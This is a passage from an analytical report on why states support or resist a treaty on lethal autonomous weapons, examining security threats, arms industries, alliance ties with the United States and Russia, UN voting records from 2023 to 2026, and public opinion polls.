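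India's submission that year had almost the opposite emphasis, arguing that the new technologies could improve compliance with humanitarian law and help developing countries, and that governments should not stigmatise them. India wanted the GGE to keep working on definitions and opposed any parallel set of rules elsewhere. Hoppenbrouwers adds that India was already using artificial intelligence for drone swarms and intelligence work.

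The difference makes sense if the two governments expect different results from an arms race. India's economy is roughly ten times the size of Pakistan's, so Pakistan would struggle to keep up and has good reason to prefer that neither country has the weapons. Hoppenbrouwers reports that Pakistan is also setting aside money for military artificial intelligence, and interprets this as a plan to match India if there is no treaty. Pakistan does not automatically support weapons bans. In November 2025, it abstained on a resolution promoting the treaty against anti-personnel landmines, according to the United Nations roll call.

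The rivalry between India and Pakistan extends to other areas of arms control. In November 2026, Pakistan and Belarus proposed a draft resolution on conventional arms control at the regional and subregional levels. The First Committee approved it by 180 votes to 2, with only India and Israel against, according to The New Indian Express' *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (2026). Mishra (2026), in *India, Israel vote against Pak-backed UN resolution*, reports that India repeated its long-held view that arms control is a global issue and denied coordinating its vote with Israel. India may have opposed the draft partly because a South Asian agreement could limit its forces against Pakistan without limiting China's.

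India is militarily weaker than China, with which it has a disputed border, yet it resists new law. This counts against the idea that the weaker side wants a treaty. One possible reason for India's position is that a treaty would not bind China in practice. Hoppenbrouwers points out that China says it supports a ban but defines the banned weapons so narrowly that the ones likely to be used in battle would still be allowed. A treaty could then restrain India against both neighbours while China gave up nothing. This explanation is plausible, but India's submission does not confirm it.

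Pakistan's proposal would require each state to investigate its own violations, with no international inspection. If Pakistan only wanted to stop India from getting the weapons, it would probably want a way to check that India was complying. A treaty might benefit Pakistan in other ways, such as by making India's programme look illegitimate or winning support from other states in Geneva.

The timing of India's move from no to yes is also hard to explain by security threats. India abstained in 2024, then fought Pakistan for four days in May 2025, with drones on both sides. On a simple threat explanation, its position should have hardened, but India voted yes that November. The change probably had more to do with the wording of the resolutions. India had said clearly that it wanted to avoid duplicate forums, and the 2024 text set up talks in New York, outside the CCW, while the 2025 text only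 encouraged further exchanges.

### Other unequal rivalries

If Pakistan's position comes from being the weaker rival, other weaker rivals should also lean towards regulation, and several do. The State of Palestine, which has long been under Israeli occupation, sponsored the 2024 and 2025 resolutions. Hoppenbrouwers quotes a Palestinian delegation's warning that systems using artificial intelligence were likely "to be tested on populations of the Global South". Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) lists Cyprus, where Turkish troops have held the north since 1974, among the sponsors. Moldova, which has Russian troops on its territory, sponsored both resolutions. According to Stop Killer Robots, Armenia joined the sponsors in 2025. Azerbaijan had used Turkish and Israeli drones to help defeat Armenia in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh.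 The Philippines, in dispute with China over the South China Sea, helped start the treaty group.

These examples show that a threatened state can support regulation, but not how common this is, because they come from a list of sponsors, which includes only supporters. Most of the sponsors, such as Malta, Costa Rica and New Zealand, have no comparable enemy, so a state does not have to be threatened to support regulation.

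Russia's neighbours in NATO are also weaker than Russia, yet several have been more hesitant than Moldova. They have a realistic prospect of obtaining advanced weapons from allies or their own industry, which Moldova and Armenia largely lack. Overall military weakness is therefore probably the wrong measure. A government's expectation of being ahead or behind in these particular weapons should matter instead, and analysts would have to estimate that from its budgets, factories and suppliers rather than its diplomacy.

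### Producers for and against a treaty

The Turkish company STM builds the Kargu-2, a small attack drone, in Ankara. UN experts reported on its use in Libya in 2020, which some accounts describe as possibly the first attack by an autonomous weapon. Creutz notes that neither states nor manufacturers seem willing to say whether the weapons in such incidents were fully autonomous. Turkey told the GGE in 2024 that it did not support new international law, and it abstained on the General Assembly resolutions of 2023 and 2025.

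Turkey has also fought Kurdish militants at home and across its southern borders for decades, but two votes in 2025 suggest that this threat does not fully explain its position. Turkey voted for the landmine resolution, on which many threatened states abstained, so it does not oppose weapons treaties in general. In November it abstained again on autonomous weapons, although the main Kurdish armed group had announced in May that it would disband. An interest in selling drones would explain both votes, but so might a wish to keep a weapon that has served Turkey well.

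Ishmael Bhila researches small states in the talks. In a 2023 interview with RSIL, a Pakistani institute for international law, he said that Turkey, India and Pakistan all start from the argument that sovereign equality means nobody should impose rules on them. Their positions then differ, he said, depending on who is developing the weapons. Bhila belongs to an organisation in the Stop Killer Robots campaign and was speaking generally, but his remark helps to explain why states with similar rhetoric make different demands.

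Israel is an even clearer example of a threatened state that produces these weapons. It has fought repeated wars, and since the 1990s it has exported the Harpy, a drone that circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it. In Gaza its army has used Lavender, a system that helps identify people as targets. Lavender does not fire anything, so it falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, but its use shows how much the army already relies on targeting software.

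In its 2024 submission, Israel argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. It also rejected the idea that human control is a legal requirement, treating it as one possible means of complying with other rules. This objection is more fundamental than India's, since states that accepted it would have little basis for a treaty built around human control. Israel moved from abstaining to voting no in 2025. It already had its enemies and its arms industry before then, so something else must explain the timing.

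States that make weapons can still support regulating them. After the November 2026 conference, CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) blamed the weak outcome on "big arms-producing nations like the US, Russia and Israel". That description is accurate, but it also fits several supporters of a treaty. Germany and Italy, both large arms exporters, backed binding rules under the CCW in 2024, as did France, a great power. Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare* (2025) lists these three with the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Switzerland among the states that want a two-tier treaty. Brazil, which has the largest arms industry in Latin America, co-authored the plan for a protocol within a year.

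Arms-producing states such as Germany and Italy can support a treaty partly because they define autonomous weapons narrowly. Germany applies the term only to weapons that act outside human control and a responsible chain of command and can set their own objectives. It classes the Patriot air-defence system as "automatic", even though a Patriot can engage targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. Italy would regulate a weapon rather than ban it if an operator keeps the final decision on whether to apply force, but by the usual definition such a weapon is not autonomous. A treaty on these terms would not affect most of what European companies sell.

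A producer's interests may therefore affect what it wants a treaty to cover, even if it supports one. Pakistan's draft uses a much wider definition and would restrict where armies can use the weapons and against which targets. Two governments that both count as treaty supporters can disagree more with each other than two governments that differ on whether the rules should be binding.

Serbia fits neither explanation well. It exports arms and has an unresolved conflict over Kosovo, but the Lieber Institute places it among the states that want to ban fully autonomous weapons altogether.

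### Ukraine

Danger alone does not determine a state's position. Ukraine is not among the loudest opponents of regulation, even though it is fighting a much larger army, it is short of soldiers, and jamming constantly cuts the links to its drones. Creutz describes the war as a testing laboratory in which human oversight of some of the weapons used is decreasing.

Yet Ukraine did not vote against or abstain on the 2023 and 2025 resolutions. It did not sponsor the 2024 or 2025 text either, so it has hardly been an advocate. This is little evidence to go on, and a lack of objections in New York does not mean that Ukraine would accept limits on its drones.

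Ukraine is willing to cast unpopular votes. In 2025 it abstained on the landmine resolution. It also joined the United States and Israel as the only states to vote against a text from Russia and China on confidence-building in outer space. The war clearly affects how Ukraine votes, but the effect depends on what is at stake and who proposes the resolution. Austria leads the resolutions on autonomous weapons and Russia opposes them. A yes vote would not stop Ukraine from using its drones, while an objection would put it on Russia's side against governments whose support it needs.

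Ukraine could decline to join a protocol, and promising not to use certain weapons would be much harder in wartime than casting a vote. Its position on actual limits will become clearer when the GGE starts to draft them.

### Russia's neighbours and the landmine treaty

Landmines provide the best evidence that threat can change a state's policy on a weapon. Russia never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and Finland and Poland joined only in 2012. In 2025, three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, both countries moved to leave, along with Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. All five cited the danger from Russia. The treaty, which they had accepted in a calmer period, now seemed to them to favour the attacker.

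The exit rules gave them a reason to act early. A state has to give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the notice runs out, it stays bound until the war ends. The CCW has a similar rule with a year's notice. A government that joins a protocol on autonomous weapons therefore cannot count on leaving once an invasion has begun. This gives a country on Russia's border a practical reason for caution, even if it has no general dislike of treaties.

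The same five countries, the Baltic states, Poland and Romania, abstained in the First Committee in 2024. Creutz writes that they probably wanted to keep all their options open against Russia. Russia was also attacking Ukraine in 2023 and 2025, but none of the five abstained in 2023, and only Poland abstained on the resolution as a whole in 2025.

In November 2025 the committee voted on landmines and on autonomous weapons two days apart, which allows a direct comparison.

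| State | Landmine treaty, 4 November 2025 | Autonomous weapons, 6 November 2025 | Paragraph on future negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Abstained | Yes | Yes |
| Finland | Abstained | Yes | Yes |
| Latvia | Abstained | Yes | Abstained |
| Lithuania | Abstained | Yes | Abstained |
| Poland | Abstained | Abstained | Yes |
| Romania | Yes | Yes | Abstained |
| India | Abstained | Yes | Abstained |
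| Pakistan | Abstained | Yes | Yes |

Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Lithuania faced the same threat from Russia at both votes, but they withheld support from the landmine resolution and supported the one on autonomous weapons. The most likely reason is that the landmine treaty banned a weapon their armies wanted to use, while the resolution on autonomous weapons banned nothing. Mines are also cheap, familiar and useful along a land border, whereas the armies could not yet know which autonomous weapons they would need or which ones a future protocol would cover.

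The 2024 abstentions may have had more to do with the New York talks than with the weapons. The Baltic states and Romania, like India, voted yes once the resolution no longer provided for such talks. A threatened state has good reason to prefer the CCW, where it can block a rule it considers dangerous. But nobody has shown that this was each government's motive, and Poland kept abstaining even after the change.

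Finland is the best example of a threatened state seeking a middle way. In 2024 it backed an international instrument that could be either politically or legally binding. It wanted as many states as possible to take part, including those that develop and use the weapons, and said the rules should leave room for national self-defence. Finland proposed to outlaw weapons that operate without any human involvement and outside a responsible chain of command, but added in a footnote that meaningful human involvement does not always require a constant connection between person and machine. This matters for a country that expects heavy jamming because, under Finland's terms, soldiers could set a drone's target, area and time limit, and the drone could still attack after losing contact with them.

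Creutz considers Finland's position on a treaty unclear, but reports that the Nordic countries were among the 42 states that said in September 2025 they were ready to move towards negotiations. Finland was then preparing to leave the landmine treaty. Creutz says Estonia objects to a treaty, although it voted for the paragraph on negotiations. These positions are compatible because the paragraph left open whether the result would be binding.

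Norway is the strongest counterexample in the region. It borders Russia, belongs to NATO and exports weapons, so both threat and industry should make it reluctant. But it voted for the landmine treaty in 2025 and sponsored the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons. It has also said that a future instrument should address whether such weapons may target people, a question most producers would rather avoid. Norway's border with Russia is much shorter than Finland's, which may explain part of their difference over mines but does not explain why Norway has gone further than Finland on autonomous weapons.

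### How much threat explains

Security threats seem to make states resist a treaty mainly when those states also have autonomous weapons or expect to get them, as with India, Israel and Turkey. Producers under less immediate threat, such as Italy and Brazil, support a treaty. So do many threatened states that are unlikely to keep up in an arms race, including several African governments at war. Considering threat and access to the weapons together explains these positions better than threat or industry alone, but the evidence comes from only a handful of countries. The explanation also needs an independent measure of which states expect to keep up, because Pakistan is investing in the technology while asking for limits on it.

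The security threats a state faces do not predict its General Assembly votes well. They cannot explain why the Baltic states abstained one year and voted yes the next, or why India's vote softened after a war. They also cannot explain why some states take the lead, since Austria, Costa Rica and New Zealand have done so without an enemy comparable to Pakistan's or Armenia's.

Security threats better explain what states want the rules to say. Finland wants the rules to allow for drones that have lost their radio link, and Germany wants the definition to exclude its air defences. Pakistan, which expects to have these weapons used against it, wants tight limits on what they may target and where. If threat matters as much as military planners think, its influence should be clearest from 2027, when the GGE begins to write clauses that would stop armies from using particular weapons.

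## Alliance ties

Many states that fear a neighbour also rely on the United States to defend them, and their caution about binding rules may come as much from that reliance as from the fear. According to the alliance explanation, a state's position depends partly on the wishes of its protector, a stronger country that has promised to defend it.

### Three possible mechanisms

The simplest mechanism is deference, in which an ally gives up its own preference because it fears that its protector will otherwise become less willing to defend it, or because it expects something in return. A government that defers should change its position soon after its protector does, and the governments that most need protection should change fastest.

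Allies also have to be able to fight together. If a protocol bound Poland but not the United States, Polish officers might be barred from passing target data to an American drone that the protocol prohibited, or from letting it fly from a Polish base. A government with this worry wants rules that its protector will also accept, or an exemption for joint operations. The 2008 treaty against cluster munitions contains such an exemption, which several American allies had requested. The concern is likely to affect the clauses an ally proposes, and to outlast any one American president because the equipment and war plans do.

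Allies may also agree because they share an outlook. Two governments with similar armies, legal advisers and enemies can reach the same view independently, and these similarities may be why they became allies. If a shared outlook explains their agreement, a state should keep its position when its protector changes position, and similar states without a protector should hold the same view.

All three mechanisms produce the same behaviour as long as protector and ally agree. Diplomatic cables could reveal the motive, but governments usually keep them secret for decades. The next best evidence comes from cases where the protector changes its position, as the United States did in 2025.

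### The American change of vote

The United States voted for the UN General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, according to the roll call, and again in December 2024. After Donald Trump returned to the presidency, it voted no in the First Committee on 6 November 2025 and in the plenary on 1 December. The US delegation objected that one of that autumn's resolutions on military artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects this objection to Trump's aim of American dominance in AI.

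The change therefore resulted from American politics rather than from anything that had happened to the allies, so it is a fairly good test of whether they defer to the United States.

The 34 allies counted below are the 29 current NATO members other than the United States, Britain and France, together with Australia, Japan, the Philippines, South Korea and Thailand. The count leaves out New Zealand, because the United States suspended its security obligations there in 1986, and the Latin American states, which have a much looser defence treaty with it. Sweden counts throughout, although it joined NATO only in March 2024.

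| Plenary vote | United States | Allies voting yes | Allies abstaining | Allies voting no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | Yes | 33 | 1: Turkey | 0 |
| 2 December 2024 | Yes | 28 | 6: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania, Turkey | 0 |
| 1 December 2025 | No | Up to 32 | 2: Poland, Turkey | 0 |

The United Nations summary of the 2025 vote names only the opponents and abstainers, so some of the 32 may have been absent.

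In 2023, 33 of the 34 allies (97 per cent) voted yes, as the United States did. So did 91 per cent of the other states outside the great powers, which makes the allies' votes weak evidence of deference. The number of allies voting the same way as the United States fell to 28 (82 per cent) in 2024 and to zero in 2025.

Changes in allies' votes are more informative than these percentages. When the United States switched from yes to no in 2025, no ally moved towards its new position and four moved away from it. None of the 28 allies that had voted yes with the United States in 2024 abstained or voted no in 2025. Of the six that had abstained in 2024, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania changed to yes. Poland had moved from yes to abstaining in 2024, when the United States was still voting yes.

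The four states that moved away are especially hard to explain by deference, because they are small or middle states close to Russia and few governments need American protection more. They had also been more sceptical than Washington in 2024, when they abstained along with Ukraine, according to the UN General Assembly roll call.

The wording of the resolution also changed in 2025, and the new text may have pleased some allies enough to hide an effect of American pressure. The vote on another resolution that year, on AI in the military domain, provides a check. The plenary voted 167 to 5 in favor, with 5 abstentions. The United States voted no, but none of the 34 allies, including Poland and Turkey, voted no or abstained.

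The allies still did not follow after a year to adjust. None of the 34 voted no in the committee in October 2026, and at most eight abstained, since one of the nine abstentions was China's.

This is strong evidence that allies do not automatically defer to the United States, but weaker evidence of what they do when it insists. Voting against the United States is common in the First Committee and usually has few consequences. 日本時事新聞 reported that on the same day in October 2026, the committee adopted a draft on the illicit trade in small arms with 178 votes in favour and only the United States against. NATO members are much more united on the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which they usually oppose because the alliance relies on nuclear deterrence. The United States may have seen no reason to press its allies over a non-binding resolution on autonomous weapons.

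The United States may also have exerted influence earlier, while states were drafting the texts. Human Rights Watch reported that the 2024 resolution did not call for treaty negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, had "vigorously opposed doing so". The United States then voted for the weaker text. Its view of a treaty therefore changed less in 2025 than its vote did, and allies that already shared that view had little to change in their own positions.

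### Israel and Argentina

Two governments outside the count moved in the same direction as Washington. One was Israel, which has no mutual defence treaty with the United States but relies heavily on its weapons and diplomatic support. The change in the American position is the most likely reason Israel went from abstaining to voting no in 2025. Israel may not have been deferring to Washington, though, since it already thought existing law was sufficient. Once the United States opposed the resolution, Israel could do the same without voting differently from its main supporter.

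Argentina's position changed more. In 2024 it told the UN that it supported negotiating a legally binding instrument, according to Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). A year later it voted against the paragraph on future negotiations and abstained on the resolution. Javier Milei was president at all three plenary votes, so a change of government cannot explain the shift. Milei supports Trump, and on 1 December 2025 Argentina, the United States and Israel were the only countries to vote against a resolution on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East.

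Political friendship between leaders therefore seems to have changed a vote where defence treaties did not. This is weak evidence because it is only one case, and Argentina still stopped short of voting no.

### The joint draft articles and the 2026 mandate

Drafting a text with the United States demands more of a state than voting does. In 2023 Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea joined the United States and Britain in submitting *Draft Articles on Autonomous Weapon Systems* to the GGE. The text would prohibit weapons that could not be used in accordance with humanitarian law, such as those designed to attack civilians, and it listed measures to help armed forces use other autonomous weapons lawfully. It resembled a two-tier treaty but would have added few prohibitions to existing law.

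All five allies could have written their own paper or none, so co-authorship shows real agreement or a wish to cooperate. The paper came two years before the United States changed its vote. By December 2025 the United States opposed the resolution and Poland was abstaining, but Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea had neither voted no nor abstained, even though they had worked closely with the United States on a legal text.

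The five co-authors did not move towards a treaty either. *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* (Moyes, 2025) lists the 42 states behind the September 2025 statement in favour of negotiations. They include 16 of the 34 American allies in the count, but none of the five. If the 16 had been chosen at random from the 34, the chance of missing all five would have been about 3 per cent. Co-authorship in 2023 thus predicted a state's later caution much better than a defence treaty with the United States, which all 34 have.

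That consistency fits both a shared outlook and a need to operate with American forces. It fits deference less well, though deference could explain why some of the five joined the paper. Canada is the most plausible example. Despite its prime minister's earlier instruction to promote a ban, it co-authored a text that mostly applied existing law. In its 2024 submission, Canada said it was unclear what gaps a new treaty would fill, according to Automated Decision Research. Canada and the United States jointly command the air defence of North America, so Canada would have had a practical reason to keep its rules close to American ones. No public document shows that this was why it dropped the idea of a ban.

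Five American allies (Japan, South Korea, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania) supported the resolution but abstained on the paragraph about negotiations. They were five of at most 32 allied supporters, while three of about 120 supporters without an American alliance did the same. Allies were therefore about six times as likely to abstain on the paragraph. But all five are close to Russia, China or North Korea, and more distant allies such as Portugal did not abstain, so location may explain the difference better than the alliance does.

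Any American lobbying after the committee vote had little visible effect on support for this paragraph of the resolution. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records that support rose from 135 votes in the committee to 138 in the plenary, while abstentions rose only from 13 to 14. Britain also gave an explanation of vote for a group of states. Governments often use such explanations to record reservations while still voting yes.

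By November 2026 the United States was asking for a non-binding document and a five-year mandate. Its 2023 text had six co-authors, but 日本時事新聞 mentions no co-sponsors for the 2026 paper. Belgium was the only NATO member, and the only one of the 34 allies, to sponsor the rival plan for a protocol within a year. So most allies sponsored neither plan.

Under the consensus rule, an ally that dislikes a protocol does not need to object if it knows that the United States will. It can let Washington take the blame, keep good relations with Austria and the campaigners, and still get the outcome it wants. So even if allies are not on the list of known opponents in Geneva, this does not show that they disagreed with Washington.

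### Japan, South Korea and Australia

Japan had explained its preference for non-binding rules well before the American vote changed. In its May 2024 submission, it said it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate without any human involvement, and argued that in a severe security environment, rules would be effective only if states agreed on them by consensus. 日本時事新聞 defended this position in its report on the conference, pointing out that a protocol without China, North Korea, Russia and the United States would bind Japan while leaving its neighbours' weapons unregulated. On this reasoning, American opposition matters to Japan even if Washington applies no pressure, because each major power that stays out makes the treaty less useful. Japan's yes votes and its abstention on the paragraph about negotiations are consistent with wanting talks but doubting the need for a treaty.

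South Korea has perhaps the strongest practical reason to keep its rules close to America's. In a war with North Korea, the two countries' forces would fight under a combined command, and a drone that only one army could use would complicate joint planning. Seoul has still disagreed with Washington in public. South Korea and the Netherlands both spoke in support of the 2025 resolution on AI in the military domain, which the United States opposed, and in 2024 South Korea hosted an international summit on the subject. It is cautious mostly about binding law, and its own arms industry or the threat from the North could explain that.

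Australia's legal arguments are the closest to those of the United States. In its 2024 submission, Australia said that humanitarian law contains "no express IHL requirement" for human control over weapons, and that states should agree on how existing law applies before considering a new instrument, according to Automated Decision Research. The United States also disputes the standard of meaningful human control, the idea that a person must retain real control over the use of force. It told the UN that no single level of human judgement suits every situation, the Lieber Institute reports. Australia also opposed moving the negotiations to another forum. It has no hostile state on its border, so immediate danger explains its position less well than it explains Japan's or South Korea's. The need to operate with American forces is a more likely explanation, since Australia has been developing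 autonomous systems with the United States and Britain under AUKUS, their 2021 defence pact. But Australia could share drones with the Americans without opposing human control as a legal standard, so its lawyers may simply agree with theirs.

New Zealand resembles Australia in region, language and legal tradition, and was once bound to the United States by the same treaty. It signed the September 2025 statement and co-authored the plan for a protocol, while Australia did neither. The contrast suggests that a close alliance makes a government more cautious. But New Zealand lost its American security guarantee because it refused to admit nuclear-armed ships. Its independent views on weapons predate that break and may also explain its position now.

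### The split in Europe

EU members in NATO were about as likely to sign the September 2025 statement as those outside it, which suggests that NATO membership did not keep governments from supporting negotiations. Of the 23 in NATO, 12 signed (52 per cent), including France. Of the four outside it, Austria and Ireland signed (50 per cent), while Cyprus and Malta did not. Counting those outside the EU, 16 NATO members signed, although Moyes gives the number as 14.

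European members of NATO are willing to support negotiations that others propose, but they seldom propose them. Stop Killer Robots' list of sponsors for the 2025 General Assembly resolution includes Austria, Ireland and Malta, which are outside NATO, but only one NATO member, Belgium. Austria, Ireland, Belgium and four governments from outside Europe also wrote the plan for a protocol. Norway sponsored the 2024 resolution, which the United States voted for, but is not on the 2025 list. It may have wanted to avoid leading a text that Washington opposed, or it may have disliked the loss of the New York talks.

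Alliance membership is only one possible reason why few NATO members lead on this issue. Neutral countries often specialise in disarmament, and Austria's campaign has its own causes. Finland and Sweden help separate the effects of membership from those of neutrality, because both joined NATO only recently after decades outside it. Sweden voted yes in December 2023, three months before it joined, and again in December 2024. Both countries signed the September 2025 statement as NATO members. Neither withdrew its support because of joining, though neither had led on the issue before.

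The date a country joined the EU predicts whether it signed the statement far better than NATO membership does. Of the 14 EU members that joined before 2004, all but Greece and the Netherlands signed. The Dutch may have stayed out because a Dutch diplomat was chairing the GGE. Of the 13 that joined in 2004 or later, only Bulgaria and Slovenia signed.

Most of those 13 are former communist states that rely on the United States for protection against Russia, which again suggests deference to Washington or a shared fear of Russia. But Cyprus and Malta, which are not in NATO, did not sign either. Hungary and Slovakia also did not sign, though their governments in 2025 were among the friendliest to Russia in the EU. Several newer members have small disarmament staffs and less experience leading such negotiations, which could produce the same pattern.

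Bulgaria shows that an eastern NATO member can openly support a treaty. In 2024 it proposed a two-tier protocol to the CCW, where the United States would have a veto. The protocol would provide for human control, above all over the choice of targets.

Austria went further in its submission, calling for rules based on human rights and criminal law as well as humanitarian law, because police forces and others might use the weapons outside armed conflict. It also wanted to ban systems that target people in ways that violate their dignity. These demands would be hard to reconcile with American views, whereas much of Bulgaria's proposal could fit inside a narrow protocol. The need to work with American forces may therefore affect what a NATO member wants in a treaty more than whether it is willing to have one.

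Blanchard and Goussac discuss nine considerations, and geopolitics is only one of them. Others include domestic conditions, timing, the scope of the obligations and who would take part. Two governments in the same alliance can easily weigh these differently.

### Belarus and Russia's other allies

Belarus, the only state outside the great powers to vote no every time, has closer ties to Russia than any NATO country has to the United States. Russia supported President Alexander Lukashenko against mass protests in 2020 and used Belarusian territory to invade Ukraine in 2022. Because its government depends so heavily on Russia, Belarus should be the state most likely to defer to an ally.

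Before the committee vote in 2023, Russia announced that it would oppose the draft resolution and four of its paragraphs, according to the UN General Assembly record. Belarus also voted against the draft as a whole. In 2025, Russia explained its vote and Belarus did not, though Belarus did explain its votes on several other texts. This pattern is consistent with Belarus following its protector and having no argument of its own, but many delegations do not explain their votes.

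Belarus does not vote with Russia on every related resolution. In the December 2025 plenary, Russia voted against the resolution on AI in the military domain, while Belarus abstained. Russia also opposed a text on AI in the command of nuclear weapons, and Belarus was not among the nine states that voted no. These milder positions suggest that Belarus's repeated opposition on autonomous weapons reflects some preference of its own.

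Russia's formal allies are no more united than America's. As with NATO, a defence treaty alone is a poor guide to how a state votes. Armenia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan belong with Belarus to the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led defence pact, although Armenia suspended its participation in 2024. All four voted yes in 2023 and 2024, and none voted no or abstained in the 2025 plenary. Armenia and Kazakhstan sponsored the 2025 resolution, and Kazakhstan also signed the September statement.

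North Korea is the only Russian ally whose vote changed as deference to Russia would predict. It abstained in December 2023, signed a mutual defence treaty with Russia in June 2024, and voted no that December. But it was sending Russia shells and later troops, so it could offer as much as it asked for, and the two governments may have been exchanging support as partners.

Belarus's votes don't reveal whether it is obeying Moscow or agrees with it. Russia has voted no every year, so either motive would have led Belarus to vote the same way.

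## Domestic advocacy and public opinion

In democracies such as Belgium and Germany, ministers must consider voters, members of parliament and campaign groups as well as enemies and allies. Many people in these domestic groups want a treaty on autonomous weapons, but the groups influence ministers in different ways.

Domestic politics could shape a state's position in two ways. Governments may follow public opinion, in which case states whose people dislike autonomous weapons should support a treaty more often than states whose people accept them. Organised campaigners may also influence a parliament or ministry even when most voters have never thought about the subject. If so, policy should change after campaigners apply pressure, and change more than in similar countries without that pressure.

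### The campaign's polls

The best-known polls come from an interested party, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (now Stop Killer Robots). It commissioned the polling company Ipsos to survey 500 to 1,000 people in each of 26 countries in December 2018. Ipsos told respondents that the UN was reviewing weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike current drones. It then asked how they felt about "the use of such lethal autonomous weapons systems in war". Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the campaign at the time, reported that 61 per cent were opposed, 22 per cent were not, and 17 per cent were unsure. Two-thirds of the opponents said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill.

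Ipsos had asked almost the same question in 23 countries in January 2017 and found 56 per cent opposed. Opposition later rose by 24 percentage points in China and 21 in Turkey, and fell by 10 in Russia. Changes that large in under two years suggest that many respondents had no settled opinion, or that the samples differed.

In October 2019 the campaign commissioned another poll, in which YouGov asked people in ten European countries whether their country "should work towards an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems". According to Human Rights Watch, 73 per cent said yes and 13 per cent said no. Support ranged from 60 per cent in Finland, where more than a quarter did not know, to 81 per cent in Ireland.

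These results are now historical. Both polls predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the arrival of AI systems that most people have used.

### Public majorities and government positions

In the table, a country is a match if most people opposed the weapons and the government supported a treaty, or if only a minority opposed the weapons and the government did not support a treaty.

| Country | Opposed the weapons, 2018 | Wanted work towards a ban, 2019 | Government position | Match? |
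|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 78% | Not polled | Against new law in 2024 | No |
| South Korea | 74% | Not polled | Against treaty talks in 2018; abstained on the negotiations paragraph in 2025 | No |
| Hungary | 74% | 78% | No view on a ban by 2020; ready for negotiations in late 2025 | Only later |
| Germany | 72% | 69% | Did not support treaty talks by 2020; ready for negotiations in 2025 | Only later |
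| Netherlands | 68% | 80% | Not working for new law in 2019; in favour of a two-tier treaty by 2025 | Only later |
| Mexico | 64% | Not polled | Called for a ban in 2016 | Yes |
| Belgium | 63% | 71% | No treaty proposal by 2020; co-author of one in 2026 | Only later |
| Japan | 48% | Not polled | Prefers non-binding rules | Yes |
| Brazil | 46% | Not polled | Called for a ban in 2017 | No |
| Israel | 41% | Not polled | Against a treaty | Yes |
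| India | 37% | Not polled | Against a treaty for now | Yes |

In an Ipsos poll of 26 countries, opposition to autonomous weapons averaged 61 per cent. It was almost the same, 62 per cent, across the five polled countries outside the great powers that were on Human Rights Watch's 2020 list of states calling for a ban: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Peru. Brazil's government had called for a ban although fewer than half of Brazilians opposed the weapons. Opposition was highest in Turkey, South Korea and Hungary, but none of their governments had called for a ban by 2020.

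India, Israel and Japan fit the claim better, because both the public and the government were relatively reluctant to reject the weapons. But all three have hostile neighbours, which could have influenced the public and the government separately. South Korea also has a hostile neighbour, yet its public was among the most opposed to the weapons.

The European governments eventually moved closer to public opinion. In 2019, according to Human Rights Watch, none of the ten governments in the YouGov poll was working for new international law. In November 2025, nine of them signed a working paper, CCW (2025), in which 44 states supported negotiations based on the GGE's draft. Hungary was one of the nine, although it had not signed the original statement that September.

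Public opinion may have had a gradual effect, but it cannot explain the timing, because the majorities already existed in 2019. It also does not explain why the Netherlands, where support for a ban was second highest, was the country that stayed out. The nine governments did less than respondents had wanted, since the paper did not commit them to a ban.

### How the wording changes the answer

Ipsos asked respondents to judge a disturbing weapon without telling them who the enemy was or what would happen if their army did not have it. YouGov asked about an international ban, which suggests that other countries would give up the weapons too. Both polls have figures for four countries in the table and for Spain, where 65 per cent opposed the weapons in the Ipsos survey and 77 per cent wanted work towards a ban in the YouGov poll. The YouGov figure was 4 to 12 points higher than the Ipsos figure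 in Belgium, Hungary, the Netherlands and Spain, and 3 points lower in Germany.

Researchers can measure such effects with a survey experiment, in which they randomly give respondents different information and compare the answers. For *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran one in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what respondents learned about the risk that an autonomous weapon would misidentify its target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about the risk affected opinion similarly in all four countries, while the type of enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were the most supportive of using the weapons overall.

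This suggests that some opposition depends on how well people expect the weapon to work. It also counts against public opinion as an explanation for national positions, because Brazilians and Americans reacted to the risk in much the same way, yet Brazil wants a protocol and the United States opposes one.

In *AI on the Battlefield?*, an experiment with 2,500 people in the United States, support for autonomous weapons also rose when respondents learned that rivals or allies were already developing them. But competition from other countries did not affect support for global cooperation to limit military AI. The same person can therefore want the weapons if other countries have them and also want an agreement under which no country does. A poll with only one of these questions will make the public look more hawkish or more dovish than it is.

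The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), which surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine places in January 2026: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". Three did not involve lethal force: finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

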